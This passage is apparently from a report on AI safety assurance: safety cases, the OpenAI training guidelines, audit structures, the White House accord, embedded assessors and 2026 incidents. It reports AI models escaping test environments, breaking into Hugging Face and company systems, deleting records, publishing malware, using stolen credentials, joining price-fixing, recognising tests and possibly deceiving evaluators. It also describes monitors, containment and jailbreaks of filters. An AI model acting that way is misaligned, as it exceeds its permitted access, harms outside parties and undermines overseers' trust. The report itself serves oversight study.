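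The contest used earlier filters, which Anthropic names as the main weakness of this evidence. The deployed filters were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat. Anthropic had also tested near-final versions and found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and it had fixes for all of them.

A more important assumption in the argument concerns the possibility that a novice could get enough help in one short session to plan the whole project and carry on without the model. Anthropic provisionally left this possibility out of its main analysis, which it considered less likely but admitted it could not confidently rule out. If a novice can do this, a jailbreak that works for a single afternoon might be enough, and evidence about how quickly the company repairs jailbreaks is much less useful.

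Some evidence depends on a separate claim being true. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage its work, partly because the company's assessments had found no dangerous, coherent goals. Anthropic separately claimed that the model could not undermine those assessments. If that claim is false, the clean results are very weak evidence, because a model capable of deceiving the testers could also have produced them.

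### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply this method to frontier training runs, before release. They cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

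卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes three groups of technical safeguards:

- *Alignment training.* People and automated tools review the training data. AI agents look for flawed training tasks that a model could exploit for high scores and repair them. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- *Containment.* Several layers of security surround the environment in which the model runs, and testers keep trying to break out of it. The developer stores records of what its agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
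- *Monitoring.* Monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training run pauses automatically.

If starting a review counts as acknowledging an alert, the automatic pause would not have helped in the incident a week earlier, when a person promptly began reviewing the alert but staff were slow to stop the job. The automatic stop that OpenAI added later deals with that delay more directly.

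Under the operational guidelines, once the training team has written its safety case, another staff member writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

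A safety case can also stop being valid. According to 卜's report, if staff discover something that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect immediately. This is the right way to treat missing evidence, since the chatbot company's case also fails when the billing count disappears, whether or not anyone has exploited the gap.

For serious incidents, the guidelines call for experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour, for example by removing one part of the training at a time. Staff can request the original records and samples of the misaligned model's output. OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible, then publish its findings and the improvements it has made. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned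 model. Such a model may have written training data or graded another model's answers, and stopping it would not undo those effects.

OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them. A developer that followed them would have a much better record of why it allowed a training run, but it would still be writing that record about its own work.

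### Developers who argue their own case

The main objection to safety cases is that a developer usually knows which conclusion it wants before it starts writing one. It may therefore look for evidence that supports each claim, stop when it has enough, and never try very hard to prove itself wrong. Military aviation provides a precedent. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

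Anthropic's 2025 report contains a much milder example. To show that jailbreaks make a model less useful, it compared the detail in jailbroken answers with that in an unfiltered model's answers, and described the unfiltered model's scores as "consistently much higher". But on one of the eight questions in its table, the jailbroken answers scored higher, by 4.8 to 4.4. Anthropic also noted that contestants had probably stopped improving their answers once they reached the pass mark, which would explain much of the gap on the other questions. The mistake hardly affects the overall argument, but a reviewer assigned to find faults would probably have caught it.

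OpenAI's dissent report is one answer to the objection, since it gives somebody that job. Its weakness is that the dissenter works for the same company and may want to join the next training team. The vetoes help because a single sceptical leader can stop a run, but some of those leaders may also be responsible for finishing it. OpenAI could show that the procedure works by publishing how many dissent reports have changed or stopped a run.

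Outsiders can challenge the case more freely. The guidelines call for giving auditors enough access to verify it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments support a wider field of third parties and consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future rules. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers access like that of employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive.

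Staff also have to feel free to disagree. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. OpenAI has said that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an employee who fears for their job is unlikely to write a forceful dissent report.

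A further reply is that developers would still make these decisions without a safety case. The same people, with the same hopes, would decide in a meeting, and critics would have nothing specific to attack. Readers can see the awkward score only because Anthropic published the table. This is a good argument for writing safety cases and publishing as much of them as possible, but it doesn't give readers a reason to believe one that nobody independent has examined.

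### AI Verify

A hospital or retailer that buys its AI rarely has the staff to write a full safety case. Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary framework that the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022, is a simpler way to combine evidence about an organisation with evidence about its system. It is built around 11 principles, including transparency, fairness, robustness and accountability.

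For each principle, a company completes process checks by answering questions about how it works and pointing to documents that support its answers. For some principles, it also runs technical tests with free software on its own computers. A bank with a model that approves loans might record why it chose a particular definition of fairness, including which difference matters to the bank. It might then measure that difference by comparing the model's error rates for men and women.

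The original software could test models that sort or predict from tables and images, but not chatbots. In 2025, the authority and the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the framework, ran a Global AI Assurance Pilot for generative AI. They paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using such systems.

Their May 2025 report on the pilot advises companies to start from the risks of the particular use, because a general benchmark may measure something that hardly matters for that use. Participants seldom had suitable test data, so people had to write realistic and difficult cases. Testers learned more when they could examine the steps inside an application. For example, if a hospital's assistant looks up a guideline before it answers, a wrong answer may come from finding the wrong guideline or from misreading the right one, and the two faults need different fixes.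 Many testers used language models to grade the answers, which saved time but required people to check the grading.

The pilot was a collection of case studies with willing participants. It shows that companies can test these applications in realistic conditions, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the testing prevented any harm. AI Verify also sets no pass mark. The bank can learn that its model wrongly rejects 6 per cent of creditworthy women and 4 per cent of creditworthy men, but it still has to decide whether to use the model.

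## Internal audit, outside auditors and boards

A bank that completes AI Verify's checks is assessing itself, and so is a developer that writes its own safety case. Large companies in other industries deal with this by having separate staff check the work and report to someone other than the manager whose work they check.

### The three lines model

The usual arrangement is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, maintains. The first line consists of the staff who make the product and run its controls. The second consists of risk specialists, who set standards and challenge the first line but still report to management. The third is internal audit, which examines both groups and reports to the board. Outside auditors and the board itself are not part of the three lines. At the imaginary chatbot company, they might share the work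 on the filter like this:

| Who | What they do about the filter | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers (first line) | Run the filter and respond to its alarms | The head of product |
| Risk team (second line) | Require every channel to use the filter and review the monthly figures | A senior executive |
| Internal audit (third line) | Compare the filter's log with the billing records | The board's audit committee |
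| Outside auditor | Repeat part of that work and attack the filter | The board and, if the report is public, its readers |
| Board committee | Ask why a known gap is still open | The full board |

Suppose someone discovers that the overnight service bypasses the filter. The engineers built the service for a large customer, and their manager would rather not interrupt it. The risk team can object, but the executive it reports to may have the same sales target. An internal auditor can take the finding to directors who can overrule the chief executive.

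Internal auditors are still employees. If they own shares in the company, a finding that delays a major release may cost them money. Outside auditors have other clients, can compare the company with its competitors, and can give customers and regulators an opinion that does not come from the company's own staff. But they know the company less well and usually depend on it for access.

A board committee has authority that auditors lack. Auditors can report that a control is failing, but they cannot order anyone to fix it without becoming responsible for the control themselves. Directors can order the fix, but they mostly rely on what other people tell them. A committee that meets four times a year and receives a ten-page summary will probably never hear of the overnight service unless an auditor puts it on the first page.

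Several sets of checkers also provide less protection than they seem to if they all use the same evidence. If the engineers, the risk team and the internal auditors each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a gap, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If they all rely on the filter's log, which has no entries for the overnight service, all three will miss the gap every time.

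### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, though later reports give Musk's company as SpaceX.

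The two-page accord has four requirements for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- *Internal controls* that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- *An internal team* that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and whether staff fix the problems they find.
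- *An independent external auditor or evaluator* that assesses whether the controls work.
- *An independent committee of the board* that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's structure is close to the three lines model but has no separate risk specialists. It includes the people who run controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and the board. A company could still have risk specialists, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already does some of their work.

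The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

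The December wording may have changed the internal team's job. Under the September text, the team was to check the monitoring, but the December phrase "monitor model safety" suggests that it will do the monitoring itself. A team that runs the monitors cannot give the board an independent opinion of them. A company following the September text would therefore need two groups, or at least two managers who report separately.

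The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably apply. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but it might also be tempted to help write the standards, and would then be auditing its own advice.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that companies have no deadline for the auditors to finish or for the safeguards to be fully in operation. The "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to cover are also undefined. A company could meet every deadline by the end of January without an auditor having tested any controls.

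The accord is voluntary and has no clear penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, their legal duties come from elsewhere, including California and the EU.

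The accord's largest gap concerns the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry requirements, but the objection is sound. Two companies could keep the same promise even if one hired a team of specialists for six months and the other hired a consultancy to read its policies for a week.

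Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality review and state in their reports what they left out. Desai also argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers work, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. In one recent product, the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC combine SOC 2, an established examination of an organisation's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

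### Designing internal audit

The accord leaves the internal team's design to each company. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues examined the main choices, which are the scope of the audits, who does them, how often they happen and what the auditors can see.

A company can staff internal audit in-house, outsource it, or combine the two, which auditors call co-sourcing. In-house auditors learn how the company works, including which teams tend to skip reviews, and they are there when something goes wrong. But few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and many of those who understand the models come from the teams that the auditors would examine. Under professional standards, auditors are presumed not to be objective about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. A researcher who moved from the filter team to internal audit in March should therefore not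 audit the filter until the following March.

An outsourced team avoids some of these ties and can bring in rare skills for a few weeks. It also takes longer to learn how the company works, and the company has to give more outsiders access to its secrets. Co-sourcing seems the best fit for most large developers. Permanent staff could plan the audits, follow up on the findings, and hire a specialist when they need, for example, to attack a filter. The permanent staff must know enough to challenge the specialist, or the company has in effect outsourced the audit.

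Audit frequency matters more in AI than in most industries because the systems change quickly. If a company audits a control once a year and the control can fail at any time, the auditors will take six months on average to notice a failure. Quarterly audits would reduce that to about six weeks. At a company that releases a model every two months, an annual audit would also miss most of the release decisions.

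A company can audit different controls at different frequencies. Auditing everything every quarter would be expensive, and the same engineers would have to keep answering the same questions. The company could compare the filter's log with the billing records automatically every day, examine every major release review soon after the decision, and look at how the board receives information once a year. An incident or a new threshold should trigger an extra audit.

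Automatic checks can compromise the auditors' independence. If the engineers rely on the auditors' daily comparison to learn when the filter is down, the auditors are running one of the company's controls. The auditors should hand the comparison over to the engineers and periodically test whether it works.

The last choice is how much access to give auditors, who need enough to choose their own evidence. If the filter team picks the 25 alerts they read, they may see only the ones the team handled best. But giving more people access to sensitive systems also gives thieves more passwords to steal. Auditors often don't need the most dangerous material. To check whether a company protects its model weights, for example, they need the list of accounts that can reach the weights, the log of who has accessed them and a test of the alarms, but seldom the weights themselves. A few vetted auditors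 could read other sensitive records on the company's premises without copying them.

Whoever does the audit work, the board should appoint the head of internal audit, set that person's pay and approve any dismissal. Otherwise the auditors report to the board only in name, because the chief executive decides whether they keep their jobs.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits. A higher level requires deeper access and lets readers take less on trust.

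Level 1 resembles the best of what outside evaluators already do. The auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and with limited access to non-public information, so their findings justify only limited confidence. At level 2, the auditors see much more of the company's internal information and examine how the organisation works as well as its systems. Level 3 requires even deeper access and depends less on the company's honesty. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. It would give enough confidence to support an international treaty, under which governments have to assume that others may cheat.

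The chatbot company's filter shows why access matters. A level 1 auditor might attack the filter, confirm that it blocks 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and accept the company's statement that every channel uses it. A level 2 auditor might interview the engineers, read the billing records and learn about the overnight service. A level 3 auditor might take the records directly from the company's systems rather than rely on a copy that somebody could have edited. A level 4 auditor might have permanent instruments on the company's network that count every request and that staff cannot alter.

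Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That is modest for companies whose own thresholds cover catastrophes, but it is realistic. Nobody yet knows how to meet all of level 4's requirements, and level 4 audits would make the auditors' own systems attractive to spies.

A high level does not mean that the company did well. A level 3 audit could establish very convincingly that the safeguards are poor.

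### What outside reviewers have found

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late and too narrow. A misaligned model could do serious damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

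Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, hopes to do the deeper work it recommends, so it would benefit if its argument were accepted. But the incidents of 2026 support the argument. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose far too early in development for a test of the final model to have caught it.

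METR has done the most visible work on companies' procedures and reasoning. Its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* covers four companies, so readers can see shared problems that a review of one developer might present as unique to that company. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including the one on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

In May 2026, METR judged that one section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still have been correct, but a board that relied on the section would have been more confident than the evidence justified. Internal reviewers often share the author's background knowledge and may fill gaps in the argument without noticing, which is a good reason to have an outsider read it.

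On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

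Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based the declaration on forecasts, so the timing does not prove that METR's finding compelled it. Still, without METR's review, readers would have had only Anthropic's August account of how fast its research was moving. NPR reports that METR's assessment alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

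Readers cannot properly check the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their own work. This is plausible, since a detailed account of what makes research faster would be useful to every competitor. But the redactions also let the company under review decide how much support its reviewer could show for an uncomfortable finding. Anthropic could reduce this problem by showing the full evidence to a second independent group and letting that group state publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

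### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a developer for weeks or months and sees models, records and staff that an ordinary outside tester would not. After Anthropic promised to bring in such assessors, Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments. They include giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

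On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their assignments, which differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
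| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a test of the monitors is also planned |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a public report |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, in order to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

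Goodfire's assignment looks the least like an audit. Goodfire's main readers are the people whose models it studies, and Mowshowitz compares the assignment to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Such work can make models safer, but it does little to help an outsider decide whether to believe OpenAI.

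Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but somebody else has to fund the work, and a non-profit may not be able to do it for six companies every year.

OpenAI has more influence over access. It must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, along with selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts and safety case documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which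 will help readers judge how far to rely on the report.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo Research has a similar agreement, under which OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the work.

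A stricter rule prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. These may well be the company's most capable models, and the public knows least about them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to it. The directors will therefore get considerably more assurance from the pilot than the public, which will depend on them to act on the findings.

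Conversations with staff are the most tightly controlled part of the programme. OpenAI has a list of employees whom Apollo's assessors may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

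Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was off for two weeks in October. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI if the engineer is mistaken, and an assessor who can find the gap in the monitor's log can report it without OpenAI's permission. But if no log exists, the assessor may be able to report the most important finding only if OpenAI is willing to confirm it. An engineer who is not on the list would also have to accept that OpenAI will hear about the conversation before it has properly begun.

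Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks these conversations show assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

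Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise but is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to. The arrangement probably falls between levels 1 and 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, since assessors see a good deal of internal evidence but OpenAI selects much of it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader follow-up assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether the limits were temporary.

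### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on speaking to assessors came a month after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals.

Chan (2026) reported on 9 October, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust, unrelated to safety concerns, but did not say publicly which information or policies were involved.

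The researchers gave a more specific account in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, without further details, and that talking to METR was his job. According to Korbak and colleagues, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was writing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they were at the time.

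Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and understood that senior staff supported the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's research to the press and wrote that they had never had a chance to answer a rumour about a shared board memo.

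Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may hold evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the same sensitive information or exposing itself to a lawsuit. The researchers have a reason to describe their conduct favourably. Both accounts could be largely true if OpenAI had a strict written policy but its staff had become used to a looser practice. Auditors would recognise this as a difference between a control's design and its operation.

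Whoever is right, an employee who saw METR's main contact lose his job without a clear public explanation has reason to say as little as possible to the next assessor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The November rules clarify this, at least for those assessments, but partly by narrowing what staff may do.

Financial auditors in Britain have a legal right to information from a company's employees, and an employee who knowingly misleads them commits a crime. AI developers could voluntarily adopt part of this arrangement by promising that anyone may speak to an approved assessor without asking permission, and by making the assessor responsible for keeping the information confidential. The board committee, rather than the managers concerned, could review any proposal to discipline an employee over such a conversation.

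### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The plants had to have private auditors measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

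Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids from chimneys. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they knew their clients needed readings that complied.

For about half the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff later repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

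Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from better auditors. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters, which were most likely to face penalties, accounted for most of the reduction.

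The original incentive can be strong. Suppose an auditor earns $100,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for four more years after the current report. If an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $200,000 in expected fees. Random assignment and a fixed fee remove that loss, and repeat measurements make dishonesty risky.

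The trial is an imperfect guide to AI auditing. Technicians can repeat a chimney reading with the same instrument, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Much of an AI audit is easier to repeat, however. A second team can rerun a sample of the safety tests, count the alerts that staff dismissed, or check how many channels use a filter. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder, because only a handful of organisations are qualified and some have worked closely with one developer for years.

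Enforcement is a larger difference. Gujarat's plants sent their reports to a regulator that could fine them or shut them down, while the White House accord has no such regulator. Truthful reports to a board committee might still change what a company does, but the directors would have to apply the pressure that the state applied in Gujarat. The researchers also made all the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much any one of them would have achieved alone.

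Without waiting for a law, the six signatories could copy the central pool by paying into a common fund that assigns auditors and checks a sample of the audits. Someone other than the companies would have to run the fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that now handles their communication with the task force, would have the same conflict of interest as its members. Under the current plan, each company will hire its own auditor by 31 December, as each plant in Gujarat did before the trial.

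## What recent incidents show

Two of the six companies that signed the accord have already published accounts of serious failures in their controls. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run for one large group of users, and that its models had attacked real computer systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that use tools to work through tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face. For each incident, an assessor would want to know what policy required, what the controls did, what tests had shown, how the failure was found, and what the company changed afterward.

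### Anthropic's missing filter

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required level 3 protections, including real-time filters. The current policy also commits Anthropic to controlling who is exempt from the filters. Tens of thousands of people had an exemption, apparently by mistake.

Anthropic pays outside companies whose workers converse with its models and judge the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the bioweapon filters did not run on any traffic through these human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. The vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

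The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking, a preventive control, and logging, the detective control that should have revealed the problem. As a result, flagged requests reached no reviewer, and the only evidence was in the raw transcripts.

Screening the contractors might have reduced the danger, but Anthropic left this to the outside companies. Many of these companies could not have screened out even the less expert attackers Anthropic worries about. The August report adds that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them. A red-teaming job, in which people try to make a model misbehave, would have been ideal for an attacker, because dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work.

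Anthropic had tested its filters extensively, including in a public contest in 2025. Its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, also covered the evidence on universal jailbreaks and how the company fixes them. All of this concerned how hard it is to get past a running filter, but no filter was running on the feedback platforms. Anthropic (2025) updated its public overview of how it was meeting its voluntary commitments in August 2025, three months into the gap, and the filter's logs would have given it no reason for doubt.

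The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the gap. After finding it, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

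The result is more reassuring about the 62 transcripts than about the red-teaming ones. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is consistent with misuse in up to about one in ten, or some 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. An attacker who had taken a red-teaming job would appear in this group. Reading the other 348 would have been a small task compared with searching 133 million exchanges. The search also depended on Sonnet 5, since nobody would have read a harmful conversation that the model failed to flag.

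Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That is probably right, but the short conversations are weak evidence for it. In its 2025 safety case, Anthropic assumed that a novice would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. A contractor with eleven months of access could have spread those questions over many short conversations.

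The filters have run on the platforms since April 2026. In the policy layer, Anthropic corrected its February rating of the risk from known weapons, raising it from "very low" to "low" and explaining that the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade", and most press coverage did focus on a different rating. Still, few companies publish corrections to their own safety reports. In the testing layer, the search was done only once. A routine check, such as sending a harmless marked request through every platform each day, would catch the next gap sooner.

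Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. One had already occurred on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider's tip led Anthropic to contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without biological filters. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

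### Claude models in tests that were meant to be offline

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the requirement in this case came from the tests. Claude was supposed to attack practice machines in an environment with no internet connection. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to the versions its customers use.

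An outside partner had built all the environments involved, and a mistake in their configuration left the internet open. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents, which do not include the one at the UK's AI Security Institute:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it had been unable to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It did this in four separate runs.
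- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

The instructions said the models had no internet access, but did not say which systems they were allowed to attack. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

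Tests before release had revealed milder forms of the same behaviour. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. But Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The behaviour became dangerous under conditions the company had never tested, in a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted targets.

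#### Two searches

Anthropic found the first three incidents because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Casar's office complains in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

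The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained the fourth incident, which was by then about seven months old.

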